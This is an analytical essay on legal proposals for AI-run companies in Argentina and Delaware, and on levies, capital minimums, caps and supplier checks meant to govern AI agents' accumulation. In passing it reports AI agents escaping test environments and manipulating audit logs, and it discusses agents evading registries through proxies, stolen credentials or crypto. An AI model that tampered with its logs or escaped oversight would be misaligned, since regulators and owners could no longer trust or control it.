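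In late November, La Nación expected the government to put the companies bill on the agenda for a special session of Congress in December (*Con el proyecto por Malvinas como eje principal*). The decree that called the session left the bill out. Congress may debate only what the decree lists, according to Infobae's *El Gobierno publicó el decreto de la convocatoria a extraordinarias* (2026). On 3 December the government added bills on carbon credits and investment incentives, but the full list in C5N's *El Gobierno amplió el temario para las sesiones extraordinarias del Congreso* still omits the companies bill. In early December 2026, Argentine law therefore had no provision for automated companies, and Congress could not create one before the new year unless the government expanded the agenda again.

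A separate investment bill, Súper RIGI, did make the list after passing the lower house. It offers tax, customs and currency incentives to large industrial and technology projects, and The Next Web describes it as a package for AI data centres. It also guarantees stability to participating projects. If that guarantee covers taxes, a later government would find it hard to tax their computing hardware. Argentina is therefore closer to competing for AI hardware than for AI-run companies.

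### Delaware's draft

Patibanda-Sanchez announced Delaware's proposal in *Fortune* with John Nay, the head of Norm AI, a firm that encodes law into AI systems. The article almost certainly appeared in July 2026. WHYY dates it to July, and Arab48's *ولاية ديلاوير الأميركيّة تدرس الاعتراف بشركات يديرها الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) covered the announcement on 17 July, though Fasken dates it to June.

The draft would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, which an AI agent would manage. It would need no directors, executives or employees. It could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and pursue any lawful business except banking. Each AIC would have a single member, either a person or another company, that must keep it adequately capitalised. The member would not be liable for the AIC's debts unless the AIC was inadequately capitalised or the member used it to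 commit fraud or deliberately break the law.

At first, AICs could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a trial under official supervision. The supervising committee would include the Secretary of State, the attorney general and the state's chief justice. An applicant would have to show a minimum level of capital and build limits on the AIC's activities into its software. The agent would check each planned action against those limits and keep a detailed log for officials to review. It would also have to warn customers that they were dealing with an autonomous company in a trial that the state did not endorse. The authorities could suspend an AIC, revoke its status or ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to dissolve it.

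The sandbox would last 30 months. According to Fasken, each company's test would generally last no more than 24 months, and the law would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it.

In October 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House oversight committee, asked Meyer for documents about the plan. He wrote that AICs could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for "reckless harmful actions", as WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reports. He was also concerned that the plan would lock out their competitors. TechRadar adds that he warned of possible federal legislation. Delaware is more exposed to such pressure than Argentina, because Congress can override any state's law, while no higher legislature can override Argentina's.

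Delaware's legislature returns in January 2027, and WHYY expects lawmakers to consider the draft then. At least one lawmaker has become more cautious. In the state's July 2025 press release, *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*, state senator Stephanie Hansen welcomed the chance to test AI in corporate governance and put Delaware ahead of other states. In September 2026, after AI companies had disclosed dozens of incidents in which their models went rogue, she told WHYY that the situation gave her "a lot of pause".

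### Does legal status make agents easier to govern?

Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that the company's most consequential act was burning down the port of Jayakarta in 1619, after which it ruled the region as a private empire. The company built the colonial city of Batavia on the site, and Harari warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia". He argued that company law exists to make sure somebody clearly answers for a company's decisions, and that Milei's plan would remove that person. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed with Harari and wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

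Milei's argument that a named company is easier to regulate than anonymous software does not answer Harari's example of the Dutch East India Company. The company had a state charter and publicly known directors. It could rule a region because it had built up ships, soldiers and territory, far from any court that might restrain it. Harari's example is therefore partly about accumulation, which registration does not limit. The comparison is loose, though, because the Dutch state had licensed the company to wage war, and neither Argentina nor Delaware proposes anything like that.

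Whether Milei is right also depends on what owners would do without the new legal form. Suppose an AIC with $200,000 of capital causes $5 million of damage. If its owner would otherwise have run an agent that nobody could trace, the victims are better off by up to $200,000. If the owner would otherwise have run the agent in their own name, the victims may be $4.8 million worse off, because the owner could have owed the full sum.

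An ordinary company would already give the owner much the same protection as an AIC, but it usually has human managers, who can lose their jobs, reputations or freedom. Critics whose views Fasken summarises believe these risks prevent a good deal of wrongdoing, and an AI manager does not face them.

Several legal scholars therefore see the AIC mainly as a liability shield. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania worries about "outsourcing liability" and calls the idea a solution in search of a problem. Andrew Baker of the University of California expects an "overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia told WHYY that Delaware has no overall plan for the harm AI-run companies could do, and has said little about which companies it would admit.

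Patibanda-Sanchez denies that the aim is to shield anyone. She wants the law to define who is liable when an AI-run company misbehaves. The draft partly supports her, since a member who underfunds an AIC loses protection from liability. But someone must decide how much capital is adequate. That is hard because it may be impossible to fully predict how AI agents behave, as Norm AI's own executives concede in a background paper that WHYY obtained. The state could demand more capital from riskier businesses, or require insurance or a parent-company guarantee. Fasken lists all of these as open questions. In Minuto Uno's *Del código al daño real*, critics of the Argentine bill similarly complain that it lacks compulsory insurance, real-time audits and any duty to make each decision traceable.

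Patrick Callahan, who chairs Delaware's AI sandbox subcommittee, rejects the comparison between the state's sandbox and the test environments that AI agents have escaped. Those environments were sealed computing systems, he says, while Delaware's sandbox is a set of legal rules. The distinction is fair, but the rules depend on the agent's log, and Fasken points to recent reports of agents that manipulated records and audit logs. Officials could trust the log only if someone other than the agent kept it or could verify it.

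Owners can also avoid the new legal form. According to Arab48, the Delaware plan draws on a 2023 study in *Science*, which found that several states' laws do not expressly forbid AI from running a company. An owner who dislikes the log and the committee could therefore keep using an ordinary LLC, and someone who runs an agent for fraud would be unlikely to apply to a panel that includes the attorney general. Legal status should make agents easier to govern when their owners want to deal openly with banks, customers and courts. It would expose other owners' agents only if banks and customers refused to deal with unregistered agents.

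### What the proposals would do about accumulation

Neither proposal appears to limit or specially tax what an AI-run company may accumulate. Accounts of the Argentine bill by MDZ, Marval and The Next Web mention no cap, reset or levy aimed at automated companies. The low corporate tax rate the government is offering investors would help such companies grow faster.

Delaware's draft sets a minimum for a company's holdings so that victims have something to collect. A cap would work against that purpose, because a court can take less from a poorer company. The minimum also would not stop owners from splitting a company to escape a cap. With a minimum of $50,000 and a cap of $250,000 (both figures invented), an owner with $1 million could register four AICs. The levies that Patibanda-Sanchez has in mind are a source of revenue, and the state would collect more of them if AICs multiplied.

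The sandbox would restrain accumulation in other ways. An AIC that doubled its holdings every year could only quadruple them in a 24-month test, and the committee could refuse to admit it. Legislators could drop these restraints if they later made the form permanent.

Both proposals would also create records needed to enforce a cap. Delaware would know the member behind each AIC and Argentina each company's ultimate owners, so either could add up what one owner's companies hold. This would be harder in Delaware, where a member can itself be a company and officials would have to trace who owns it.

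The two cases somewhat support the prediction that states will compete for AI-run companies, since officials in both places openly say they want to attract them. They give less support to the idea that competition removes all responsibility. Delaware's draft has kept a member who can become liable, and Argentina's governing party moved towards stricter rules when experts objected, even though it wanted to attract investors. This evidence is early, and it comes from two proposals that no legislature has passed. Under both, the responsible party may turn out to be another company.

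An owner trying to escape a cap elsewhere would care more about whether the company could keep growing than about who is answerable for it. On the terms reported so far, Argentina would set no limit, and Delaware would mainly limit how long the trial could last.

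## The view that limits can hold where agents need markets and suppliers

An owner can move an AI-run company to another state's register by filing papers, but the company will not grow unless somebody buys from it, transfers its money and rents it computing power. Some economists and legal scholars therefore think governments should regulate these transactions and worry less about where a company registers. A state with many customers could charge every agent that sells to them. A state where the big banks and cloud providers do business could order them to turn some agents away. Both states could do this without the consent of the agent's home state.

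Most of these writers want to tax AI companies or make agents pay for the harm they do. They say little about limiting how much an agent may hold, and some of their mechanisms suit that purpose much better than others.

### When leaving pays

An owner who thinks only about money will leave a state once the levy costs more than leaving does. Leaving has a one-off cost, such as legal fees, and a lasting cost, which is the profit from any customers or suppliers the agent loses. Suppose an agent holds *H* and the levy takes a share *t* of it each year. Moving costs *M*, the lost access is worth *a* a year, and the owner discounts the future at a rate *r*. The owner leaves when

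*tH*/*r* > *M* + *a*/*r*

A 2% levy on constant holdings of $1 million costs $20,000 a year. At a discount rate of 5%, the whole stream of payments is worth $20,000 ÷ 0.05 = $400,000 today.

Suppose re-registering the company abroad costs $10,000. If the levy covers only companies on the state's own register, the agent keeps all its customers after the move, so the owner spends $10,000 to save $400,000. If the levy covers every agent that sells to people in the state, the owner can avoid it only by giving up those sales. If those sales bring in $30,000 of profit a year, worth $600,000 today, leaving costs $610,000 and the owner does better to stay and pay. Leaving would become the better choice only if the state charged more than 3.05%.

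However, a levy that holds today may fail later even if the rate stays the same, because an agent's holdings can grow faster than its profit from a market. If this agent's holdings grow by 3% a year after the levy while its yearly profit from the state stays at $30,000, its yearly bill will exceed that profit after about 14 years.

A cap can cost an owner more than a levy does. If an agent has $3 million and the cap is $1 million, its owner must withdraw $2 million. If that money earns 8% with the agent and 5% elsewhere, the cap costs the owner $60,000 a year, or $1.2 million in present value, so customers worth $600,000 would not keep this owner in the state.

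The condition leaves out owners who stay and hide part of what their agents hold. They keep their customers and avoid the levy, but risk a penalty.

### Charging where the customers are

A source levy is a charge that a state collects where the customer is, wherever the seller is based. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) tested several taxes in a computer model of an automating country whose AI belongs to a foreign company. He assumes the company can charge more than it costs to run the AI, because rivals can rent similar chips but cannot easily reproduce its model or brand. The excess, which economists call a rent, comes to about 13% of the country's output.

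Ordinary corporate tax does not reach almost any of the income a foreign AI company earns in Britain. Suppose the company's British subsidiary sells £1 million of AI services a year. It spends £750,000 on servers and staff and pays its parent £250,000 for a licence to use the model, so it makes no profit and owes no corporate tax. A 10% levy on its British sales would still collect £100,000, and a 30% tax on the licence fee sent abroad would collect £75,000.

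Wossnig ran each tax until the simulated economy settled down, with these results:

| Policy | Revenue, as a share of output | Share of the country's capital that foreigners end up owning |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on the AI or robots | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

The last column is about accumulation. The foreign owner uses its rent to buy more of the country's capital, and a tax on the rent leaves the owner less to reinvest. But the percentages depend on Wossnig's assumption that the owner spends the whole rent on assets in that country. If the owner takes the whole rent home as goods, its share of the capital falls to zero.

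In Wossnig's model, the levy on AI revenue raises the same amount whether all the servers are in the country or only a fifth of them, because he defines the levy by where people use the AI. The owner can still get around it by sending the licence fee through a low-tax country and reporting part of the rent there. When Wossnig made this easier, revenue from a combination of taxes fell from about 7.6% to 5.3% of output, and the foreign share of capital rose from 34% to 48%. If the owner responds to the taxes by supplying less AI, output settles at about four fifths of its untaxed level.

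Wossnig notes that a tax only American AI providers pay gives American customers a reason to buy from foreign ones. A source levy avoids this problem because it charges both. A foreign agent with no limit at home therefore gains no advantage in the American market, though it may still grow faster everywhere else.

The comparison fits AI agents best when they earn their money by selling to people. It fails for an agent that trades on foreign exchanges with its own funds, because that agent has no customers for the state to find. A levy on sales also does not depend on wealth or even on profit. If two agents each sell $500,000 of services a year, and one makes a profit of $250,000 while the other makes $25,000, a 10% levy takes $50,000 from each. That is a fifth of the first agent's profit and twice the second's.

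Other governments may also object. The United States has threatened tariffs in response to digital taxes on its companies, and Wossnig reports that Canada repealed its tax and India dropped a similar levy. A state with a large market has strong leverage because it can restrict access, but an exporter's home state can threaten to close its own market in return.

### How firms and regulators respond to each other

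Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, describe the contest between governments and technology companies as a game with three steps:

1. A government regulates what companies do inside its borders, where it has staff, information and the power to use force.
2. Each company complies, leaves the market or evades the rule. By evasion they mean moving the activity to a country with lighter rules while still selling to the original customers.
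3. The government puts up with the evasion or extends its rule to what companies do abroad.

How easily a company can evade a rule depends on what it sells. Officials can stop a shipment of cars at the port, so a carmaker cannot avoid a rule about cars by moving its factory abroad. Digital services cross borders much more easily. Google scanned the books for its book search in the United States, where it could rely on the doctrine of fair use. Europeans could search the results, but European copyright law did not apply to the copying because it had not happened in Europe.

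Lancieri and colleagues nevertheless think evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies expect governments to reach step 3. American and European competition authorities now prosecute cartels that raise prices at home, wherever the members made their deal. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, after an American court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails it stored in Europe. The act lets American investigators obtain data from American companies wherever the companies keep it.

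An owner could copy Google's approach by leaving a small agent in a state that has a cap and building up the money in a company abroad. The state could respond by applying the cap to the worldwide holdings of any agent that sells there. The cartel cases suggest that governments can enforce rules of this sort, but a cartel raises prices in the country that prosecutes it, where officials can see them. Money in a foreign account has no such visible effect, so the government would have to find out what the account held, which is much harder than finding out what an agent sold to the state's citizens.

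Few governments extend their rules this way, since companies then face conflicting orders. For example, one state might require AI-run companies to hold at least $250,000 to pay for any damage they cause, while another bars them from holding more than $200,000 anywhere. No such company could lawfully operate in both. A lenient state can also gain jobs as well as revenue from hosting companies. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, where the government had more and more reason to keep taxes and regulation light as technology firms brought well-paid work and exports.

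### When one market sets the rule for the world

A state with a large market may not need to enforce its rules abroad. Companies sometimes follow the European Union's rules everywhere because that is easier than treating Europe separately, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the "Brussels effect." Apple, for instance, switched its phones to USB-C charging worldwide after the EU required it.

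In a summary of their article, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold set out the conditions under which one jurisdiction's strict rule spreads to others. A powerful jurisdiction has to regulate early and strictly. Companies must be willing to adapt to the rule, and must find it cheaper to adopt it everywhere than to make several versions of a product. Other countries must not push back hard. Lancieri and his colleagues doubt that these conditions hold for AI, because governments care too much about security and industrial advantage to let another jurisdiction set the rules. Meta and Apple have delayed or withheld some AI models in Europe instead of changing them.

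Limits on accumulation differ in how well they meet the condition about versions. A European levy on sales would raise money in Europe but would not spread, because sellers would pay it only on their European sales. A cap on each agent's worldwide holdings would not spread easily either. The same agent cannot be under $1 million in Europe and over it in Asia, but its owner can run a small agent for Europe and a large one for everywhere else at almost no extra cost. A large market could export a cap only by applying it to the combined holdings of all an owner's agents, and some owners would then prefer to give up the market, as the earlier example with a $1.2 million loss suggests.

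### Making suppliers check

Some agents have no identifiable owner to tax, and others have no customers in the state, but they still have to buy things. In their August 2026 essay *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Cowen, an economist, and Pearson ask whether the law could restrain untethered agents by making them hold money that a court can take. They took the idea from the rules that make American banks put more of their own capital at risk. They explore the idea but don't recommend it.

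An obvious difficulty is that nobody can give orders to an agent that answers to no one. Their mechanism puts the duties on the businesses it deals with:

1. An agent registers and receives a digital credential, similar to the key of the A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose. It uses the key to identify itself when it opens an account, uses a website or makes a deal.
2. To register, the agent puts up a minimum amount of capital.
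3. Suppliers refuse agents that cannot show a credential. Cowen and Pearson would begin with computing power, which every agent needs.
4. A person, company or registered agent that deals with an unregistered one may become liable for the harm it causes.

Liability is meant to make suppliers keep refusing unregistered agents. Suppose a cloud provider could earn $500 by renting servers to an unregistered agent that has a 2% chance of doing $50,000 of damage. Without liability, the provider would profit from the deal. If it has to pay for the damage, its expected bill is $1,000, so it does better to refuse. This works on a provider whose assets a court can reach, but one in a country that ignores the rule would still take the $500.

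Cowen and Pearson borrow a comparison from Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. A ship at sea is subject to enforcement simply for having no nationality. Rajagopalan would likewise treat an unregistered agent as a "stateless vessel, presumptively unlawful", which any law-abiding provider may turn away. Nobody has to catch the agent first, and each provider that joins the system makes it harder for agents to operate outside it.

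The comparison with ships explains why refusal might work better than it explains what happens next. A ship is a single valuable object, so a court can seize and sell it to pay its victims even when nobody can find the owner. A cloud provider that shuts down an agent may have stopped only one of several copies, and the agent's money may be in a crypto wallet that no court controls. A ship's registration also doesn't show how many other ships its owner has, so a state that wants to limit the fleet needs further information.

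Rajagopalan's own scheme is stricter than Cowen and Pearson's because responsibility for an agent must always trace back to a human, whereas they are concerned with agents that have no such person. A cap on each owner's total would also require that link to a human. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* describes how she assembles the scheme from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones and road vehicles, in six layers that run from registration and identification to financial responsibility and suspension.

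Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, would attract agents into a register by offering them something. His framework has three tiers:

- basic registration, which gives an agent a unique identifier
- standard registration, which adds legal protections, with limited liability as an incentive
- full registration, which requires a surety bond, a guarantee that money will be available for claims, and an agreed way to settle disputes

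He expects the records to support an insurance market that keeps the system going without government orders. Such a register could help find agents, but it would be a poor way to impose a cap because nobody has to join. If membership meant giving up $2 million of holdings, the owners the cap was meant for would stay out.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) come closest to proposing a limit on accumulation. They fear that agents could gather financial power too quickly for regulators to follow, at the direction of criminals or, in future, on their own. They suggest restricting the kinds of transactions agents may make, requiring compliance checks before agents can pay for anything, and freezing the accounts of rogue agents. They also warn that tight restrictions could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, which have few identity checks and irreversible payments. Developers could partly address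 this by training agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human authorises it. That depends on developers cooperating, and someone who wanted an agent to hoard cryptocurrency could authorise it.

### A minimum is easier to enforce than a maximum

Cowen and Pearson propose a minimum of capital so that an agent has enough to lose, whereas a cap is meant to stop it from having too much. Both would use many of the same tools, including credentials, refusals and liability, but under a cap an agent would have to prove that its holdings are below a limit rather than that they are large enough.

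Suppose an owner's agents hold $300,000 in a bank, $500,000 in a stablecoin wallet and $400,000 in a company abroad, for a total of $1.2 million.

If the rule is a minimum of $250,000, the owner can prove compliance by showing the bank account. The official doesn't need to know about the other two balances, and finding them would only strengthen the owner's case. To verify compliance with a cap of $1 million, the official has to see all three balances, because omitting any one would bring the reported total below the cap, and must also be confident that there is no fourth.

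A cap also reverses the owner's incentive to disclose assets. The owner has the best information about them, and has reason to share it under a minimum but to conceal it under a cap. Gaps in the records don't undermine a minimum, but they can let holdings exceed a cap undetected.

A bank statement is not enough to prove that an agent meets even a minimum, because the agent could borrow $250,000 for the day of the inspection or owe the same sum to someone else. Cowen and Pearson point to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that met their capital requirements suffered losses that their balance sheets had not captured. They expect an agent's true net position across everything it controls to be much harder still to establish. For a minimum, a state can mostly avoid this problem by taking the money as a deposit or demanding a bond like Werbach's. It has no equivalent for a cap, because a deposit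 cannot show that an agent has no secret accounts.

Complete records would require banks, crypto exchanges, cloud providers and company registers, including those in other countries, to report what they hold for each owner. The identification system that Hadfield and colleagues describe shows how hard this could be even if everyone cooperated. To protect privacy, an agent would show a pseudonymous identifier that hides its owner's name and normally reveals little else. A bank could confirm that the agent had an owner, but two banks comparing records might not discover that their agent customers had the same one. Only the registry could make that link. Under the proposal, it would release sensitive data only through due process after an agent had caused harm, but enforcing a cap would require the links all the time.

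Agents could also move money outside the records. Cowen and Pearson note that an agent could pay a person to open an account for it, operate through many companies at once, or let others use its key so that a signature no longer identified one holder. They are not convinced that administrative costs would discourage agents from multiplying companies, because an untethered agent may have few operations to disrupt. Anyone enforcing a limit would face the counting problem again, and would also be unable to trace the owners.

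A state could make the task easier by limiting what agents buy instead of what they own. Before renting an agent more chips, a cloud provider would check a registry to confirm that the agent's owner had allowance left, and the registry would then deduct the rental. The owner would have to show permission to get the chips, much as an agent under a minimum has to show money. A hidden $5 million would not increase the allowance. None of these authors proposes such a ration, but it fits Cowen and Pearson's observation that hidden wealth is partly trapped, because an agent still has to exchange it for hardware, energy and other things people sell. The ration would require most large providers to use the same registry, and it would miss agents that run on hardware their owners bought outright unless chip sellers checked the registry too.

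### Whether transaction levies avoid the problem

In a reply to Cowen and Pearson, the economist James Broughel suggests that computing providers and payment companies collect a small fee on each transaction an agent makes. They would not need to know how much money the payer has left. He compares the fee to charging a penny for each email. People would hardly notice the cost, but nobody could afford to send ten million spam messages. He argues that email never had a convenient place to collect the penny, while agents' transactions already pass through companies that send bills.

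Broughel defends the use of such companies against critics who point out that American officials have pressed banks to drop lawful but unpopular businesses. He thinks those officials chose the wrong targets and lacked open legal authority, but that enforcement through intermediaries is legitimate when a public law aims it at conduct nobody defends. A limit on accumulation does not clearly meet that standard, because many people would defend an agent's right to earn money for its owner.

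His fee is meant to stop abuse on a huge scale, and it would do very little to limit how much wealth an agent accumulates. At one cent per transaction, an agent would owe $10,000 for a million tiny payments but one cent for a single payment of $1 million.

A levy proportional to each payment comes closer to what a limit needs. Like a flat-rate levy on holdings, it takes the same total however many agents share the money. But the burden depends on how often an agent spends. If an agent with $1 million pays out that amount ten times a year, a 0.2% levy costs it about $20,000, the same as a 2% levy on its holdings. If it pays out that amount only once a year, it owes $2,000. An agent that hoards its money pays the least, although the limit is meant to discourage hoarding.

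The levy would have to be very high to stop growth altogether. If an agent doubles its money every year by reinvesting all of it ten times, the levy would have to take about 7% of each payment to keep its holdings from growing. At that rate, an agent that reinvested equally often but earned only 10% a year before the levy would lose about 45% of its holdings a year.

A proportional levy on payments may even encourage agents to become larger. Suppose five agents each add $20 of work to a product and sell it on, for payments of $20, $40, $60, $80 and $100. A 1% levy on these payments comes to $3. A single agent that does all five jobs and sells the product for $100 pays $1. Agents that trade with each other often could get a similar saving without merging, by keeping a running tab and paying only the difference each month.

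A transaction levy therefore avoids the need for complete records of what agents hold, but it does not cap their holdings. If the state charges everybody, it also need not tell agents from people. The public might tolerate a penny on each payment, but would not tolerate a 7% charge. If the state exempted humans, agents would have a reason to pay through human accounts.

### Who would stay outside

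Cowen and Pearson expect that some computing providers will not comply, some agents will run on private hardware, and some will steal credentials. They concede that their scheme would mainly catch agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with". Setting the minimum too high would also push agents out of the scheme, just as an 80% capital requirement on American banks would push much lending to less regulated firms. States might set different minimums, which would give agents a reason to shop around.

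Registration also poses a problem at the start, because an agent with no backer needs money to register and so must first have earned and stored it outside the system. Cowen and Pearson still expect most agents to register, because an agent outside the system cannot easily buy property, enforce a contract or keep money safely with a bank. They do not claim to know how many would find these benefits worth registering for.

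Broughel replies that every regulation misses some offenders. People open bank accounts with false papers and hide behind shell companies, but that is no reason for banks to stop checking identities. He would judge the scheme by whether it improves behaviour at the margin. That test seems fair for a minimum on what agents hold. If nine agents in ten hold enough to compensate their victims, most victims are better off. The test does not suit a cap meant to prevent danger, because a single agent that evades the cap could be enough to cause the harm.

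A minimum pushes out agents too poor to pay it, whereas a cap gives the richest agents the most reason to leave, and they can best afford to. Suppose an owner could permanently escape a 2% levy on holdings by spending $5 million on private hardware, without losing customers. For an owner with holdings of $1 million, escaping the levy would be worth only $400,000, far less than the hardware costs. For an owner with holdings of $100 million, it would be worth $40 million, a gain of $35 million after paying for the hardware. A state can counter this by making large agents lose more customers and suppliers when they leave, but not by raising fixed costs such as registration fees.

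Cowen and Pearson worry more about what their scheme would do to the agents that stay. Once money determines what agents can do, those that want it most and have the fewest other goals may end up with most of it. Agents that would have behaved well might then have to copy them to keep up. They add that a reputation for honesty also helps an agent earn money, so a market where trust matters might reward decent agents. They do not know which effect would be stronger.

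That worry supports combining their minimum with a maximum, though they do not argue for this themselves. Insurance could ease the conflict between the minimum and the maximum. Cowen and Pearson note that drivers rarely have enough savings to pay for a serious accident, so the law makes them buy insurance. An agent with $200,000 and a $5 million policy could compensate its victims without controlling $5 million. The insurer would still have to know which agent it was insuring, because an agent that could abandon its identity after a claim would also escape its bad record.

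## Do capital and computing leave when one state's rules are stricter?

LoPucki expects owners of AI-run companies to leave any state that restricts them. Wossnig thinks a state with enough customers can tax AI wherever its owner is based. Neither measured how many owners move, and nobody seems to have done so for a limit on AI agents. The nearest evidence comes from moves prompted by older rules. Multinationals have reported their profits in tax havens, companies have changed their legal homes, rich people have emigrated to escape wealth taxes, and Bitcoin miners shipped machines out of China after it banned mining. Both the cost of moving and the amount that left varied widely across these cases.

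### Profits on paper

A multinational can report profit in a country where it does little business while its staff and customers stay where they are. Gidron, Wier and Zucman, in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, describe three ways of doing this. A subsidiary in a high-tax country can sell to a sister company in a tax haven at too low a price, or buy from it at inflated prices. It can borrow from the sister company and pay it interest. Or the group can give the sister company its patents, trademarks or algorithms, so that the subsidiary has to pay royalties for them.

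Companies do not label these profits as shifted, so economists have to infer the amount. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022), in *The Missing Profits of Nations*, did it like this:

1. For each country, they divided the profits of foreign-owned firms by the wages those firms paid, then did the same for local firms.
2. In most countries the two ratios were close, with foreign firms slightly less profitable. In havens, foreign firms were far more profitable. In Ireland in 2015 they made about $8 of profit for each dollar of wages, while local firms made about 50 cents.
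3. They assumed that without shifting, foreign firms in a haven would have the same ratio as local ones. A foreign firm that pays $10 million in Irish wages and reports $80 million of profit "should" have reported $5 million, so the other $75 million counts as shifted.
4. Across all havens this came to $616 billion in 2015, or 36% of the profits that companies made outside their home countries.
5. They used records of cross-border royalties, interest and management fees to work out which countries the money had come from.

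The result depends most on the third step. Foreign firms in Ireland might earn more per worker because they are in more profitable industries, but Tørsløv and his colleagues found that differences in industry, equipment and research spending could not explain the gap. They also added up the abnormally large payments flowing into havens and got $649 billion, close to their figure from profits and wages. Garcia-Bernardo and Janský (2021), in *Profit Shifting of Multinational Corporations Worldwide*, used multinationals' country-by-country profit reports instead and estimated that companies shifted more than $850 billion in 2017. The exact sum is uncertain, but both methods give estimates of hundreds of billions of dollars.

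Gidron and colleagues' latest estimate is that multinationals shifted $1,038 billion in 2023, or 34% of their foreign profits. The share was about 4% in 1975, although the figures before 2015 rest on the assumption that American companies always accounted for about half of the total. The share peaked just before 2018, when an American tax reform cut the corporate rate from 35% to 21% and put a minimum tax on some foreign income. American multinationals shifted more than half of their foreign profits in 2018 and 41% in 2023, while the share for all other multinationals rose from 27% to 31%. Gidron and colleagues call this analysis provisional, but it suggests that a large state can bring some profits back by narrowing the gap in rates and taxing what its companies report abroad.

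The 34% resulted from decades of tax differences among many countries, so it is a poor guide to how much leakage to expect when one state adds a levy or raises its rate by a point. It also leaves out the profits that companies make at home, which are more than four fifths of the total. Shifted profits are only 6% or 7% of all corporate profits.

An AI-run company would probably behave more like a multinational than like a local bakery, though. It can set up a foreign sister company by paying a registration fee, and its most valuable property may be software, which multinationals already move abroad. Licence fees like those of the British subsidiary in the earlier example would then accumulate abroad under the same agent's control.

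Garcia-Bernardo and Janský found that most of the shifted profit went to countries with effective tax rates below 10%, and that a logarithmic curve described the relation between profits and tax rates better than a straight line did. On such a curve, halving a rate from 10% to 5% has about the same proportional effect as halving it from 40% to 20%. A state with a levy therefore stands to lose less to a neighbour that charges slightly less than to one that charges almost nothing.

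### The legal home of a company

Delaware is a recent and fairly good test of how many companies re-register elsewhere when a state becomes stricter. In January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down the $56 billion pay package that Tesla had given Elon Musk. Legal 500's *"DExit" in Review*, written by lawyers at the firm Cravath, describes this and other rulings from the same year that made it harder for founders and large shareholders to defend deals in which they had a personal interest. Nevada and Texas rewrote their company laws to attract companies that were unhappy with Delaware. To move, a company needed only to complete the paperwork and get its shareholders' approval.

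Few large companies have moved their legal home out of Delaware. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counts 33 listed companies worth at least $250 million that left between January 2024 and July 2026, and five that moved in. There are 3,579 American listed companies of that size. *The U.S. Reincorporation Race*, by the shareholder advisory firm ISS, reports that Delaware is the legal home of 62.5% of the companies ISS covers. If Delaware's share of the larger companies is similar, about 1.5% of its large companies left in those two and a half years.

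Verstein (2026), in *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census*, found that founders created about 30% more Delaware corporations in 2025 than in 2024, while the rest of the country saw no significant increase. He does not know why. The rise began before Delaware's legislature announced its main concession to complaining companies, so the concession cannot fully explain it.

A limit on accumulation mostly concerns the largest holders, so counting the companies that leave understates how much their departures matter. Tesla was worth $582 billion when it left Delaware, and Dell was worth $258 billion. In the first half of 2026, Delaware had 87% of new stock-market listings by number but only 7% by value, because SpaceX, worth $1.77 trillion, chose Texas.

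The companies that left Delaware were also mostly those with a reason to leave. Legal 500 found 49 companies that had proposed leaving by March 2026. All but nine had a dominant founder or shareholder, or were in technology or a related field. Most Delaware companies had little at stake in rulings about controlling shareholders, so the fact that they stayed is weak evidence that companies would stay under a cap on AI agents, which would directly affect every company it bound.

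The companies themselves cited the law more often than money as a reason to move. Nolledo, Wenger and Wendt's *The State of US Reincorporations* covers 16 proposals from the second half of 2025, ten of them to leave Delaware. Of the 16, 81% cited the legal environment, 50% cited Delaware's franchise taxes and fees, and 38% cited the risk of lawsuits. Companies could give several reasons, and they had an interest in choosing ones that shareholders would like.

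Shareholders stopped some of the moves. Legal 500 counted nine cases in which they voted a proposal down or the board withdrew it, and in June 2026 a proposal by the aircraft maker Archer Aviation won only 31% support. Other shareholders can't block a move when one person has control. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, moved to Texas on its controlling shareholder's written consent, without a meeting. The AI-run companies in Delaware's draft law would each have a single member, so no one could outvote an owner who wanted to leave.

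Delaware's changes to its rules may matter more than the number of companies that left. Shareholders approved only five departures in 2024, but by March 2025 the legislature had amended the law twice to undo much of what the judges had decided, the second time within about a month of the bill's introduction. This is better evidence that states repeal their limits than anything in the theoretical literature, because the threat of an exodus was enough to change the law. Delaware is an extreme case, however, because few other states depend so heavily on company fees. Private companies pay about two thirds of those fees, though they hardly figured in the news about departures. A state that earned little from AI-run companies could more easily let them go.

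### The owners of wealth

Re-registering a company abroad does not help an owner whose state taxes residents' worldwide wealth. Norway, for example, taxes the global wealth of anyone who is resident there for tax purposes, so an owner who wants to stop paying has to emigrate or lie to the tax authority.

Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing top wealth*, used Scandinavian government records to measure how many wealthy people leave when wealth taxes rise. They found that raising the top wealth-tax rate by one percentage point reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2%. Many of these people own businesses, which do worse after the owner leaves, but the effect on the whole economy is small. In the 2024 version of the study, Jakobsen and colleagues estimated that these departures reduce employment by 0.02%, investment by 0.07% and value added by 0.10%.

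A higher wealth tax still raises more revenue after departures on this scale. If a state doubles its levy from 1% to 2% and 2% of the taxable wealth leaves, revenue rises by 96% instead of 100%. If 2% of taxpayers leave and they are ten times as rich as the average taxpayer, they take 20% of the wealth, and revenue still rises by 60%. Revenue would stay flat only if half the wealth left.

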